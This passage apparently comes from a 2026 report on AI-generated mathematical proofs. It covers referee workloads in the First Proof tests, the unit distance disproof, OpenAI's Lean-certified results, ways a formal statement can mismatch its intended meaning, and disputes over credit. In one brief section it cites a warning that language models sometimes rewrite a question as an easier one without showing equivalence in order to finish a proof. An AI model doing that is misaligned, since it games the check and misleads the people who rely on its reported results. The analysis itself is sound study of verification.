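Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions in the second batch, for a total of 78 to 117 expert readings. That is about five to seven readings for each of the 17 accepted solutions. Several systems often solved the same problem, so the accepted solutions covered only seven problems, or 11 to 17 readings per solved problem.

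The third batch, in October 2026, had the same number of referees per solution. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, using newer models, solved nine of ten problems, and that GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other three systems' scores as four, three and zero. One system left five problems unanswered, so the referees had 45 solutions to read, and 23 were correct.

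| | Solutions | Expert readings | Accepted or correct | Readings per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second batch, all systems | 39 | 78–117 | 17 | 4.6–6.9 |
| Second batch, ProofCouncil | 9 | 18–27 | 6 | 3.0–4.5 |
| Third batch, all systems | 45 | 90–135 | 23 | 3.9–5.9 |
| Third batch, ProofCouncil | 10 | 20–30 | 9 | 2.2–3.3 |

These ratios count readings, not hours. First Proof did not report how many hours the referees spent. If all 30 referees in the second batch worked through both days of the meeting, they spent 60 working days, or about three and a half per accepted solution. That seems plausible compared with *QEDBENCH* (2026), in which 48 evaluators spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs, or about 21 hours each.

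The ratios also leave out much other work. Before the test, another expert had refereed each human solution. Problem authors gave quick opinions on the AI solutions, and editors read all the reports and made the decisions. The referees could compare each attempt with a known answer, which nobody has for an open problem. They also did not have to check whether the question was misstated or had already been answered, which took Google's team longest. Some accepted solutions were far from ready for a journal. The referees agreed that one, a correct but overlong topology proof, would not meet publication standards.

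However, the Princeton system accounts for a quarter of the solutions but only one pass, and without it the second-batch ratio drops to between 3.6 and 5.4. A referee who has worked through one solution to a problem can also probably read the next one faster, particularly if it uses the same idea. A journal that receives only one AI paper on a problem would not save that time.

Better models reduce the number of readings of bad proofs, but each good proof still has to be read by every referee assigned to it. ProofCouncil's last score is already close to that minimum. Once models reach it, the number of readings grows in proportion to the number of results, unless editors accept fewer referees or let software do some of the refereeing. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has already turned the second-batch reports into a test for automatic graders.

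Producing the proofs has become very cheap. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's second-batch run cost $117, or about $23 per accepted solution, and GPT-6 Astra's third-batch run cost $36, or about $5 per correct solution. ProofCouncil scored better but cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct solution. Even $210 would not pay for many hours of a specialist's time.

In its third batch, First Proof tried to shift some of the sorting back to the AI systems by giving wrong answers negative scores, so that a system did better to submit nothing than a bad proof. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left five problems unanswered, which spared the referees 10 to 15 readings, and got three of the other five right. Humanize, built on a model that anyone can download, submitted solutions to all ten problems, and the referees needed 20 to 30 readings to establish that all ten contained major errors.

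## The unit distance counterexample: a machine proof rewritten by people

Many people had worked on the unit distance problem, unlike most of the questions that Google and First Proof put to AI systems in early 2026. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that probably everyone in combinatorial geometry has thought about it. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about the problem. Outside mathematicians had already checked the proof and written their own version, which they call "digested" and "human-verified".

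### Pairs of points one apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart when n points are drawn on a plane. For five points the maximum is seven pairs, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

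A finer grid with the same number of points can have more unit pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, points five steps apart along a row are at distance 1, and so are points separated by three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point far enough from the edge now has 12 partners. A 16 by 16 grid has 480 unit pairs at spacing 1 and 976 at spacing 1/5. A spacing of 1/√65 allows 16 partners per point, but many of them would lie beyond the edge of a grid this small, so the total drops to 912.

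Larger grids have room for finer spacings that give each point more partners. Erdős calculated that the number of pairs can reach n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. As n grows, the term c/log log n shrinks very slowly towards zero. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and by 1995 he was offering $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

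OpenAI's model proved that for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. The conjecture is therefore false, because it says that any excess over 1 in the exponent must shrink to zero as n grows.

### From the grid to larger number systems

The construction starts from Erdős's grid. If we treat the plane as the complex numbers, the grid points become the Gaussian integers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The prime 5 factors among them as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is the diagonal step of length 1 in the fine grid. Every prime that splits this way gives two factors to choose from, so t such primes give about 2^t different unit steps. But each new prime also makes the grid finer, so it takes many more points to fit the steps in, which is why Erdős's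 count grows so slowly.

The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. Algebraic number theory studies systems called number fields, which have their own whole numbers and factorizations. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its members. In a suitable field of degree 2f, each of t chosen primes splits into f pairs of factors, which allows 2^(tf) combinations. Only some of these yield a usable step, but the model chose fields in which at least one in H^f does, for a fixed H smaller than 2^t. The number of usable steps therefore grows exponentially with f.

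The whole numbers of such a field, divided by a fixed number, form a grid in f complex coordinates, or 2f dimensions. Each step has length 1 in every coordinate. The model took the grid points inside a bounded region and kept one coordinate of each, which flattens them onto the plane. No two points land in the same place, and the steps still have length 1. Because the primes are fixed, the number of points n is at most e^(Bf), while the average point has at least e^(cf) partners, where B and c are constants. The average number of partners is therefore at least n^(c/B), a fixed power of n. The proof needs infinitely many suitable fields, and a method Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 supplies them.

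Most people had assumed the conjecture was true and tried to prove it. Will Sawin of Princeton describes another obstacle to finding a counterexample in his part of the joint paper. Anyone generalizing Erdős's grid would naturally choose one number field and take more and more of its points. Every field then gives the same bound as the ordinary grid, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree and made no progress. He had also considered letting the degree grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

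### Who checked it, and in what order

The model received an AI-written statement of the problem, according to OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*. People looked at its answer only after an AI grading pipeline had graded it correct with high confidence. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, credits Lijie Chen with running the model and colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney with verifying the proof. After some AI-assisted checking and rewriting, OpenAI sent a draft to outside mathematicians, including several number theorists.

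Sellke and Sawhney approached Daniel Litt because he knew Golod and Shafarevich's construction. Litt writes that he soon convinced himself the proof was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who also contributed to the joint paper, says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, so not every author checked it line by line. Gowers would still have recommended the result to the Annals of Mathematics without hesitation.

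The AI grader was right about this proof, but OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and did not say how many wrong proofs the grader had passed. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, complains that we have "a numerator but not a denominator". OpenAI did publish the model's success rate on this one problem, about half at the largest computing budget, but we can't work out from that how much expert time the grader saves across a batch. In Google's sweep of Erdős problems, most of the answers the verifier accepted were fundamentally flawed.

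Marcus also quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who believed mathematicians had found the counterexample inside a long transcript and extracted the proof themselves. OpenAI has since published the model's final answer verbatim, and it is a complete proof.

Statement fidelity caused no trouble, even though an AI had written the problem statement. The statement used Erdős's sharper conjecture, with log log n in the exponent, whereas mathematicians often quote a looser one, that the exponent tends to 1. The counterexample refutes both. The outside experts accepted the argument without a formal proof. The online repository *Erdos90* now holds one, written later in Lean.

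### What the rewriting added

The joint paper has nine authors: Alon, Bloom, Gowers, Litt, Sawin, Arul Shankar, Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* also gives nine. Kallel and El Louadi say five and name the first five in alphabetical order, so they probably worked from a shortened list. They also say the group digested the proof within a day. The paper did come out on the day of the announcement, a Wednesday, but Litt mentions spending part of a weekend on variants of the proof after checking it, so the group evidently had at least several days.

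Digestion made the proof slightly longer, from about three pages in the model's raw answer to about four. OpenAI's own edited exposition takes up roughly eight pages, plus an appendix of background. The raw answer is short partly because it presents several facts as standard without giving references.

Alon and colleagues traced the ideas to earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument to study number fields, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes split throughout an infinite tower of fields. Wood objects that ChatGPT's paper did not properly credit such closely related work. If a human author left it out, readers would assume the author didn't know it, but a model has in some sense seen all of it.

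The group also simplified the argument. The model had used a large set of primes and had to balance the size of that set against the complexity of the fields. Sawin saw that a single prime was enough with high powers of its factors, and the paper uses 101 as its example. The model had built its fields in a tower whose degrees grow by powers of 3, and Wang suggested powers of 2, which are easier to handle.

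With these choices the authors could calculate δ, which the model had left unspecified, and they got about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin then improved every step and raised it to 0.014. Even that is small, because n^0.014 does not reach 12, the number of partners in the grid with spacing 1/5, until n is around 10⁷⁷.

Others built on the proof almost at once. The online table *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists nine further entries from 21 to 25 May, several of them made with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The highest gives an exponent of 1.0358, and all nine are labelled "unverified". Even on a famous problem, small improvements appeared faster than people confirmed them.

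A larger advance came on 27 May, when Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, again using number fields of growing degree. The conjecture says that for any finite set of numbers, the set of all sums of two members or the set of all products of two members must be nearly as large as the square of the original set's size. Levent Alpöge found a one-page disproof of Erdős's sharper unit-distance conjecture, though his proof gives a weaker bound than the original disproof. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* contains a version in Lean. In July, Tao (2026), in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, reworked the constructions with as little algebraic number theory as possible, as an exercise for himself and with some help from AI in summarizing the arguments.

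### Odorless proofs

Two months before the announcement, Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, warned of a flood of papers that are correct and new but build nobody's intuition. They argue that experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", an early impression of whether it has a clear strategy, where the hard parts are and how it relates to earlier work. People who write proofs usually convey much of this without trying. Training a system only for formal correctness doesn't encourage this, so the system might produce "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass a proof assistant but give readers far less insight than they expect.

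Litt called the unit distance proof clever and natural, Shankar thought it very "human", and Wood found it beautiful. But people had already used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the exposition in the version they call the AI proof. Their praise is therefore better evidence about the ideas than about the model's writing.

The raw answer lacks much of what Klowden and Tao worried about losing. It gives no reason to expect growing degrees to help, which Sawin later had to explain. The model's choice of powers of 3 also puzzled Alon and colleagues, who found only a line in its chain of thought (the working it wrote before answering) about possible "nuisances" with powers of 2. They could reconstruct most of the missing explanation because the proof used number theory that several of them already knew. A proof with unfamiliar steps would have been much harder to understand.

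Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better. They have learned that deep number theory bears on such problems, but they have not gained the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. That seems fair, and the sum-product result supports the "yes". The case only partly tests the odorless-proof argument, though, because Klowden and Tao were writing about systems trained specifically for formal correctness. OpenAI describes its model as general-purpose, and the model wrote its proof in prose.

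### Why it took days rather than years

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this case with one of the ten results OpenAI published in August. That result was still in dispute four weeks later, which they attribute to a shortage of qualified readers. In May OpenAI had a single major result to present and could look for readers with the right expertise before announcing it. Wood believes the same group, given the same amount of time a month earlier, would have found a counterexample themselves. But nobody had a reason to bring them together until a model produced a proof.

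The proof was also easy to understand for such an important result. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He suspects the list for this proof would be fairly short, perhaps starting with "look for a counterexample" and going on to generalizing the known grid. Understanding AI reports that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture after a small hint. Wang thinks the final proof was smoother to check because it was short, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail.

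Some of these advantages could extend to hundreds of results. Many AI proofs may be short and rely on known techniques, particularly if models succeed mainly by combining existing ideas. A company can also recruit readers in advance, at least to check correctness, which Litt did quickly. Finding enough people to digest the results is harder. Assigning nine people to each of the 372 results OpenAI released in October would create 3,348 places to fill, and even three per result would create 1,116. Experts could each take several places, but they would have less time for each result.

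Intense interest is the advantage least likely to carry over to other results. Bloom had put the unit distance problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems a month before the announcement, and mathematicians were eager to understand the answer. Litt kept working on variants after he finished his check because he was curious about the proof. A company could pay people to check several hundred results, but most of those results would not interest specialists as much.

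## OpenAI's ten results of August 2026: formal proofs and their meaning

OpenAI had outside mathematicians read the unit distance proof before announcing it in May. When it released ten more results on 1 August 2026, it relied mainly on a formal proof of each, written in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, produced the arguments and translated them into Lean, and people used the model to prepare manuscripts. OpenAI published the manuscripts, which run to 249 pages, with the Lean proofs and the model's own account of how it had found the results.

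| Chapter | Problem | What the model proved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sphere packing | A lower ceiling on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space |
| 2 | Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially better limits on how many codewords can all stay a given distance apart |
| 3 | Non-sofic groups | A group exists that finite permutations cannot approximate |
| 4 | Connes's rigidity conjecture | Infinitely many different groups share one von Neumann algebra, so the conjecture is false |
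| 5 | Arithmetic circuits | Computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant, takes more arithmetic than anyone had proved |
| 6 | Quantum parallel repetition | If two players with entangled particles cannot always win a game, their chance of winning n copies at once shrinks exponentially |
| 7 | Closest vector problem | Even finding a lattice point roughly as close as the nearest one is NP-hard |
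| 8 | Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior lattice point |
| 9 | Multicolour Ramsey numbers | The size at which a network must contain a one-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours |
| 10 | Extremal graph theory | Two conjectures about networks that avoid given patterns are false |

OpenAI says finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026) and Kallel and El Louadi report that figure as the cost per problem, but either amount is small. Willison notes that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, reproduced half the results within 24 hours using Claude Fable, a model already on sale. Marcus suspects that OpenAI's real advance was finding out which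 problems a model could solve. Alpöge knew that solutions existed, which is a large hint, but his partial replication still suggests that other companies could have produced many of these proofs.

### What the certificates left to read

OpenAI's Lean files pass the usual tests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports a count of zero for `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that the word still appears in the repository, in a folder of files for the checking tool comparator, because each of those files states a theorem without its proof.

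A proof that relies on a lemma containing `sorry` would still compile, but Comparator would reject it because OpenAI's settings allow only the three standard axioms and `sorry` counts as a fourth. The main files also avoid `native_decide`, a shortcut that makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. OpenAI also turned on an option, described in Reservoir's *Comparator*, to run every proof through a second kernel, nanoda.

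The remaining question was whether the statements meant what OpenAI said. The repository's metadata listed the whole collection as "agent-reviewed", so the reviewer on record was an AI agent. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no human expert had checked the statements, although they concede elsewhere that someone might have done so without recording it. OpenAI says its staff helped with the formalization and that the company takes responsibility for its correctness.

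Kallel and El Louadi compared the size of the proofs with that of the statements, which a human reviewer still has to read. The ten proof files total 20.6 MB and the twelve statement files total 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement for the Connes result is 223 lines long, which they call an afternoon's work for the right reader. Because the kernel has checked the proofs, the reviewer does not have to read them to know that the theorems follow from the axioms.

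The twelve short files are harder to read than their size suggests, because they contain 218 local definitions, which are written in the file itself instead of taken from Mathlib. A reader has to compare each one with the standard meaning of the term, as with the definition of "even" in the toy theorem. More than half of the definitions are in three statements: spherical codes (60), the closest vector problem (40) and Connes (22). The Ramsey and non-sofic statements have only three each.

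noze's reading of the repository on release day also found twelve main theorems and the same review status, but noze did not count definitions or measure files, so those figures rest on Kallel and El Louadi. They recommend using library definitions wherever these exist, but don't report how many of the 218 have a counterpart in Mathlib. If most do not, OpenAI could hardly have avoided writing its own. The count also gives a trivial abbreviation the same weight as a definition of a Turing machine.

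Kallel and El Louadi argue that machine checking removes an incidental check on a theorem's statement. A referee who worked through a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and would usually notice if the statement was odd. When the kernel checks the lines instead, someone has to read the statement deliberately.

### Connes's rigidity conjecture

The Connes result led to a public dispute. The conjecture concerns groups, which are sets whose members we can combine and whose combinations we can undo. The two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a group if we add them with carrying and drop any overflow, so that 01 + 01 = 10. They form a different group if we add them without carrying, so that every member added to itself gives 00, as in 01 + 01 = 00.

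Every group has a von Neumann algebra. To build it, one represents the group's members as matrices, usually infinite ones, and includes all their combinations and limits. Our two groups of binary numbers have the same algebra, four separate copies of the complex numbers, so one can't tell from the algebra whether the addition used carrying.

In 1982 Alain Connes conjectured that such a loss of information is impossible for groups that meet two conditions. The first, the infinite conjugacy class (ICC) condition, is that the group is infinite and every member g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates (members of the form hgh⁻¹). Our four binary numbers fail it, because each is its own only conjugate. The second, property (T), is a kind of rigidity. Whenever the group acts on a Hilbert space (a space of vectors that may have infinitely many dimensions) without changing lengths and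 almost fixes some vector, it must exactly fix some nonzero vector.

OpenAI's counterexample is an elaborate version of the carrying trick. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains how it works. Each group combines a commutative group D with another group, H, that rearranges D's members. The combined group's algebra depends on D only through a space built from D, the sizes of regions in that space, and how H moves its points. The model found two versions of D, one with carrying and one without, whose spaces match in all these respects, so the combined groups have the same algebra.

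The groups themselves still differ, because only one contains an element of order four, meaning that its fourth power is the first to equal the identity. Such an element cannot come from H, because the only element of finite order in H is the identity.

OpenAI's model extended this pair to an infinite family. Weisstein notes in the MathWorld encyclopedia entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* that the family also answers Sorin Popa's later question of whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra.

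Zhou had a counterexample too, and had assembled a draft by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and other AI tools found most of the construction under Zhou's guidance. Zhou's two groups use the same D and H and differ only in how H acts on D. The two actions differ algebraically, but a change of coordinates involving squares and products makes them match on the space that the algebra depends on. OpenAI's chapter acknowledges Zhou's work as independent.

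Specialists may have been less surprised than the problem's age suggests. Zhou writes that they had come to think the original conjecture was too broad, because mathematicians had since found many more kinds of groups with property (T). Cyril Houdayer has formulated a narrower version for higher-rank lattices, the geometric groups that inspired the conjecture, and neither counterexample affects it.

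### Six ways to formalize the wrong theorem

Kallel and El Louadi list six kinds of mismatch between a formal statement and the intended one. They mean the list as a checklist for reviewers and do not claim that OpenAI made any of these mistakes.

**The order of "for every" and "there is" can change.** This can alter a statement's meaning, since every person has a mother but no one is the mother of every person. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of the formal Kepler theorem, where the error constant may depend on the packing. They think the intended theorem has a single constant for all packings, but either version is enough to answer Kepler's question about density in all of space.

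**The formalizer can replace the question with a more convenient one.** The Kepler team did this openly when it counted balls in a finite region instead of defining density as a limit.

OpenAI's Connes file has its own definitions of the ICC condition, property (T) and the von Neumann algebra. If a mistake made any of them differ in meaning from the standard definition, the theorem would state something else under the same name.

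**The statement can cover too few cases.** Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes. OpenAI's definition of property (T) covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group, and Kallel and El Louadi leave it to an expert to decide whether this matters. This does not matter for the countable groups in this theorem. If such a group almost fixes a vector in a Hilbert space from a higher universe, that vector and everything the group can turn it into lie in a smaller part of the space. The lowest universe contains an exact copy of this part, so OpenAI's definition already covers the case.

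**A formal proof about computation can use a wrong model of a computer.** A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. OpenAI's file on the closest vector problem defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP. If a mistake had left that version of NP nearly empty, almost any problem would count as NP-hard, and the theorem would be true but wouldn't show that the closest vector problem is hard.

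**The formal object may not be the one people care about.** For example, someone could prove that a program is secure when the program in the proof differs from the one people run. Kallel and El Louadi classify the Connes dispute as an example of this problem.

AI systems can introduce such mismatches while trying to finish a proof. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a January message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) warned that models sometimes rewrite a question as an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. Comparator prevents this only if someone has made sure that it compares against the right statement.

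### The argument over the Connes proof

A critique of the Connes result appeared within a day of the release. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the critic claimed to have traced the entire Lean development and found that OpenAI's groups do not satisfy the ICC condition. If correct, this would have invalidated the result, because without that condition even our two groups of binary numbers would refute the conjecture.

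A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique in public, and commentators found what looked like an error in its group theory. The argument then turned to who had written the critique. The institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. Someone posted an audit of the document's revision history, and some participants decided the matter by asking language models. Four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi considered the dispute unresolved. They found no public record of a qualified specialist reading the 223 lines and explaining what they meant.

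Kallel and El Louadi take no position on the mathematics and say that the community failed to reach a verdict. But the certificate had already resolved this objection on the day of the release. OpenAI's formal theorem is that groups with certain properties exist. By their account, the ICC condition is one of those properties, and the file defines it in the standard way. They describe the dispute as being about whether some lemmas, proved for one class of groups, apply to the groups in the construction. Lean checks this, and it would have rejected the proof if the lemmas did not apply.

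If the groups in the Lean file differed from the ones described in the manuscript, OpenAI would have to correct the manuscript, but the groups in the file would still disprove the conjecture. The Connes dispute therefore seems to be a poor example of the sixth kind of mismatch.

A reviewer would still have had to check the other definitions, including property (T), the algebra and what it means for two algebras to be the same. For the last of these, OpenAI's statement requires a match that also preserves the trace, a way of measuring size inside the algebra, so it is at least as strong as a disproof needs to be. Kallel and El Louadi think checking the definitions takes a specialist in von Neumann algebras who reads Lean fluently and can spare several days, and there are very few such people. But two people could share the work, one who knows the algebra and one who knows Lean.

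Specialists looked at Zhou's counterexample. Zhou thanks Houdayer and two other professors for comments, and another colleague for reading the manuscript carefully. Zhou formalized only selected parts of the argument, but specialists could check it without reading Lean. This second counterexample gives an independent reason to believe that the conjecture is false, though it cannot show that the statement in OpenAI's Lean file is the right one.

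The dispute is therefore weaker evidence that nobody could judge the result than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. It mainly shows that a certificate is of little help to people who don't know how to use it. The participants could have settled the objection by running the check and reading a few lines about conjugacy classes, but they argued about whether the critic was real.

### Can a machine check what a statement means?

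Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can entirely take over reading statements. Drawing on Fetzer's argument about programs and hardware, they say a formal check can only compare a statement with another formal version of the question, which would also need checking. They call this the grounding regress, and it ends only when a person judges that one of the versions means what mathematicians had in mind.

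The same difficulty affects tests of autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Researchers score autoformalization systems on informal and formal statements that people have already paired. A good score is evidence that a system translates well, but it doesn't guarantee a correct translation of a question that nobody has yet paired with a formal statement.

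The regress argument is convincing about formal proof, but it doesn't show that only a person can make the final judgment. A language model can compare an informal question with a Lean statement, much as a mathematician does. Neither the model's opinion nor the mathematician's would be a proof. Whether to rely on the model depends on how often it is right, which has to be found by experiment, and on whether mathematicians want to leave that decision to software. OpenAI's release recorded an AI agent as the reviewer, and the regress argument alone is no reason to think the agent made a mistake.

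The argument also leaves open how much work the final judgment takes. Shared libraries can greatly reduce that work, because once experts agree on a definition, such as that of property (T), every later theorem can use it. Lean runs a public leaderboard for formalization that works roughly this way. Reviewers check each problem in advance, Mathlib's definitions cover most of what the statements need, and comparator verifies the solutions automatically. However, most of these problems already have known solutions, and research often needs definitions that no library contains.

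AI systems could write such libraries too. In *Tau Ceti*, a project listed by Reservoir, AI systems write all the code, while people direct the work and review the plans. Another project listed there relies on automatic style checks and language models' judgment instead of Mathlib's demanding human review. It has grown to about 900,000 lines of Lean from 129 projects. A reader who uses a definition from this library doesn't have to write it again, but probably still has to check what it means.

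Two teams could also formalize the same conjecture separately and then try to prove in Lean that their statements are equivalent. If one team had made a slip, the statements would usually not be equivalent, and the attempted proof would expose the slip. This would not expose a misunderstanding that both teams shared, or a mistake in the original source, such as the condition that Erdős left out of problem 75. Testing definitions on familiar cases takes less work. For property (T), one could prove that every finite group satisfies the formal definition and that the integers do not.

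An algebraist who doesn't read Lean could ask an AI system to translate the formal statement back into English. The system should not see the original question, and it would help to replace the names in the file with meaningless labels first. Otherwise it might translate `IsEven` as "is even" regardless of how the file defines it.

Kallel and El Louadi accept that engineering can shrink the task, but say it cannot supply a person to do it. These methods would at least make such a person easier to find, since someone could do much of the job without knowing both von Neumann algebras and Lean.

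### Eighteen assessments

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) organized a review of all ten chapters, which they describe in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*. By 27 August their public archive held 23 documents, 18 of which assessed particular chapters, and every chapter had at least one assessment. Reviewers confirmed no errors in the main results. They had not fully checked some analytic steps in chapter 8, on Ehrhart's conjecture, and the paper lists that chapter as the first priority for further work.

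Sienicki and Sienicki had begun with an objection of their own, reporting an error in the proof about quantum games in a note dated 3 August. One lemma sets aside rounds of the game one at a time, each time choosing a round that the players lose with a probability above some threshold, say 10%. As they read it, the proof said to continue as long as the average chance of *winning* a remaining round was above 10%. They gave a counterexample in which the players win both of two rounds with probability 95% and lose both otherwise. The rule then says to continue, but the chance of losing each round is only 5%, which is below the threshold.

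Their counterexample was correct, but the mistake was not in OpenAI's proof. The text they were reading was missing a bar over a symbol, and that bar changed the symbol's meaning from "win" to "lose". They corrected the record and now use the episode to argue that reviews should also be checked. Even if OpenAI's proof had contained the mistake, the theorem would have been safe, because they had shown how to repair the lemma and OpenAI had a formal proof of the result.

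Sienicki and Sienicki are cautious about how much their audit can show. They took part in the reviews they summarize, so they are not independent, and they used generative AI to help organize, write and check the article. The 18 assessments vary in depth and do not come from 18 independent reviewers. Kallel and El Louadi's paper has different limits. One author is a strategy consultant, the other works at a management institute in Tunis, and they generalize from two cases at one company. Their measurements are useful, but neither paper can replace the opinion of specialists in the ten fields.

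Later research that built on the results may be better evidence that specialists understood them. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, soon used the ideas of chapter 3 to construct another non-sofic group, and Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom found more. In the closest vector problem, OpenAI's model had shown that approximating the closest vector within a factor of n^(1/400) is NP-hard, where n measures the size of the problem. Another preprint raised this factor to nearly n^(1/8). For n equal to a million, the factor would rise from about 1.04 to nearly 5.6. Some of the follow-up papers also used AI, so not all of them show what people had learned without it.

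### Credit for earlier work

Mathematicians also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, as Wood had complained about the unit distance paper. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI presented it as new. He calls this research misconduct.

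flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a blog post hostile to OpenAI, points out that the manuscript does cite Miller's paper, but only once and for a preliminary step. If Miller is right about the main argument, that could mislead readers more than leaving the paper out, because they would assume that the citation covered everything OpenAI had taken from it.

The existence of a non-sofic group stunned Fournier-Facio at first. He and his colleagues then traced the key step to ideas in a 2016 paper by Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Thom. Thom still called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Fournier-Facio thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, and he blames the company's publicity. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems for at least a decade, which the two papers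 contradict.

Scientific American reports that OpenAI later softened that sentence, and flyingpenguin adds that the page kept its original date, with no note about the change. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the results and meets the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and that it planned small updates to the paper.

In its announcement, OpenAI had also argued that claiming human authorship for an AI-generated proof would be dishonest. This rule reasonably divides credit between the model and the company's staff, but Miller and Fournier-Facio asked for credit for the people whose ideas the model had used. Lean cannot help with this, because a formal proof does not record where its ideas came from. Both complaints came from mathematicians who knew the earlier papers well enough to recognize the arguments.

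## Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis: famous problems proved with AI

The ten problems in OpenAI's August release were known mainly to specialists. Between September and November 2026, mathematicians and AI systems settled two of the most famous problems in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Both are Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. All of the new proofs have formal certificates in Lean, but some are much easier for people to follow than others.

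### Fluids that break down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity and p its pressure, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f and ∇·u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side is the sum of the push from differences in pressure, the friction inside the fluid (ν measures how thick it is) and any outside force f, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Without the friction term, these are the Euler equations. The open question, as Quanta Magazine explains it, was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or some tiny part of it can start to move infinitely fast. Mathematicians call such a breakdown a singularity, or blowup.

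The official prize problem allows a proof of blowup to use an outside force, as long as the force is smooth. Every flow satisfies the equations for some force f. One can find f by substituting the flow into the first equation and taking what is left over. When the flow breaks down, f usually does too, so the hard part is to find a flow that becomes singular while f stays smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked on such constructions for years with pencil and paper. In a Mastodon post, Tao (2026) describes their method. They add a small, finely rippled correction to an existing flow. The flow amplifies the ripples exponentially but is hardly affected by them. Shortly before blowup, the ripples come to dominate the flow, and the next, finer correction is added to them. Their earlier published results, on similar equations, used a force that was not completely smooth.

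Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used AI models from several companies to make the force smooth for the Euler equations. Lean verified their proof on 22 August, and they spent the next two weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. They released it on the night of 7–8 September, earlier than planned and before they were happy with the writing. Even so, Buckmaster could explain the main ideas to Tao by phone, which took half an hour according to Gamburd.

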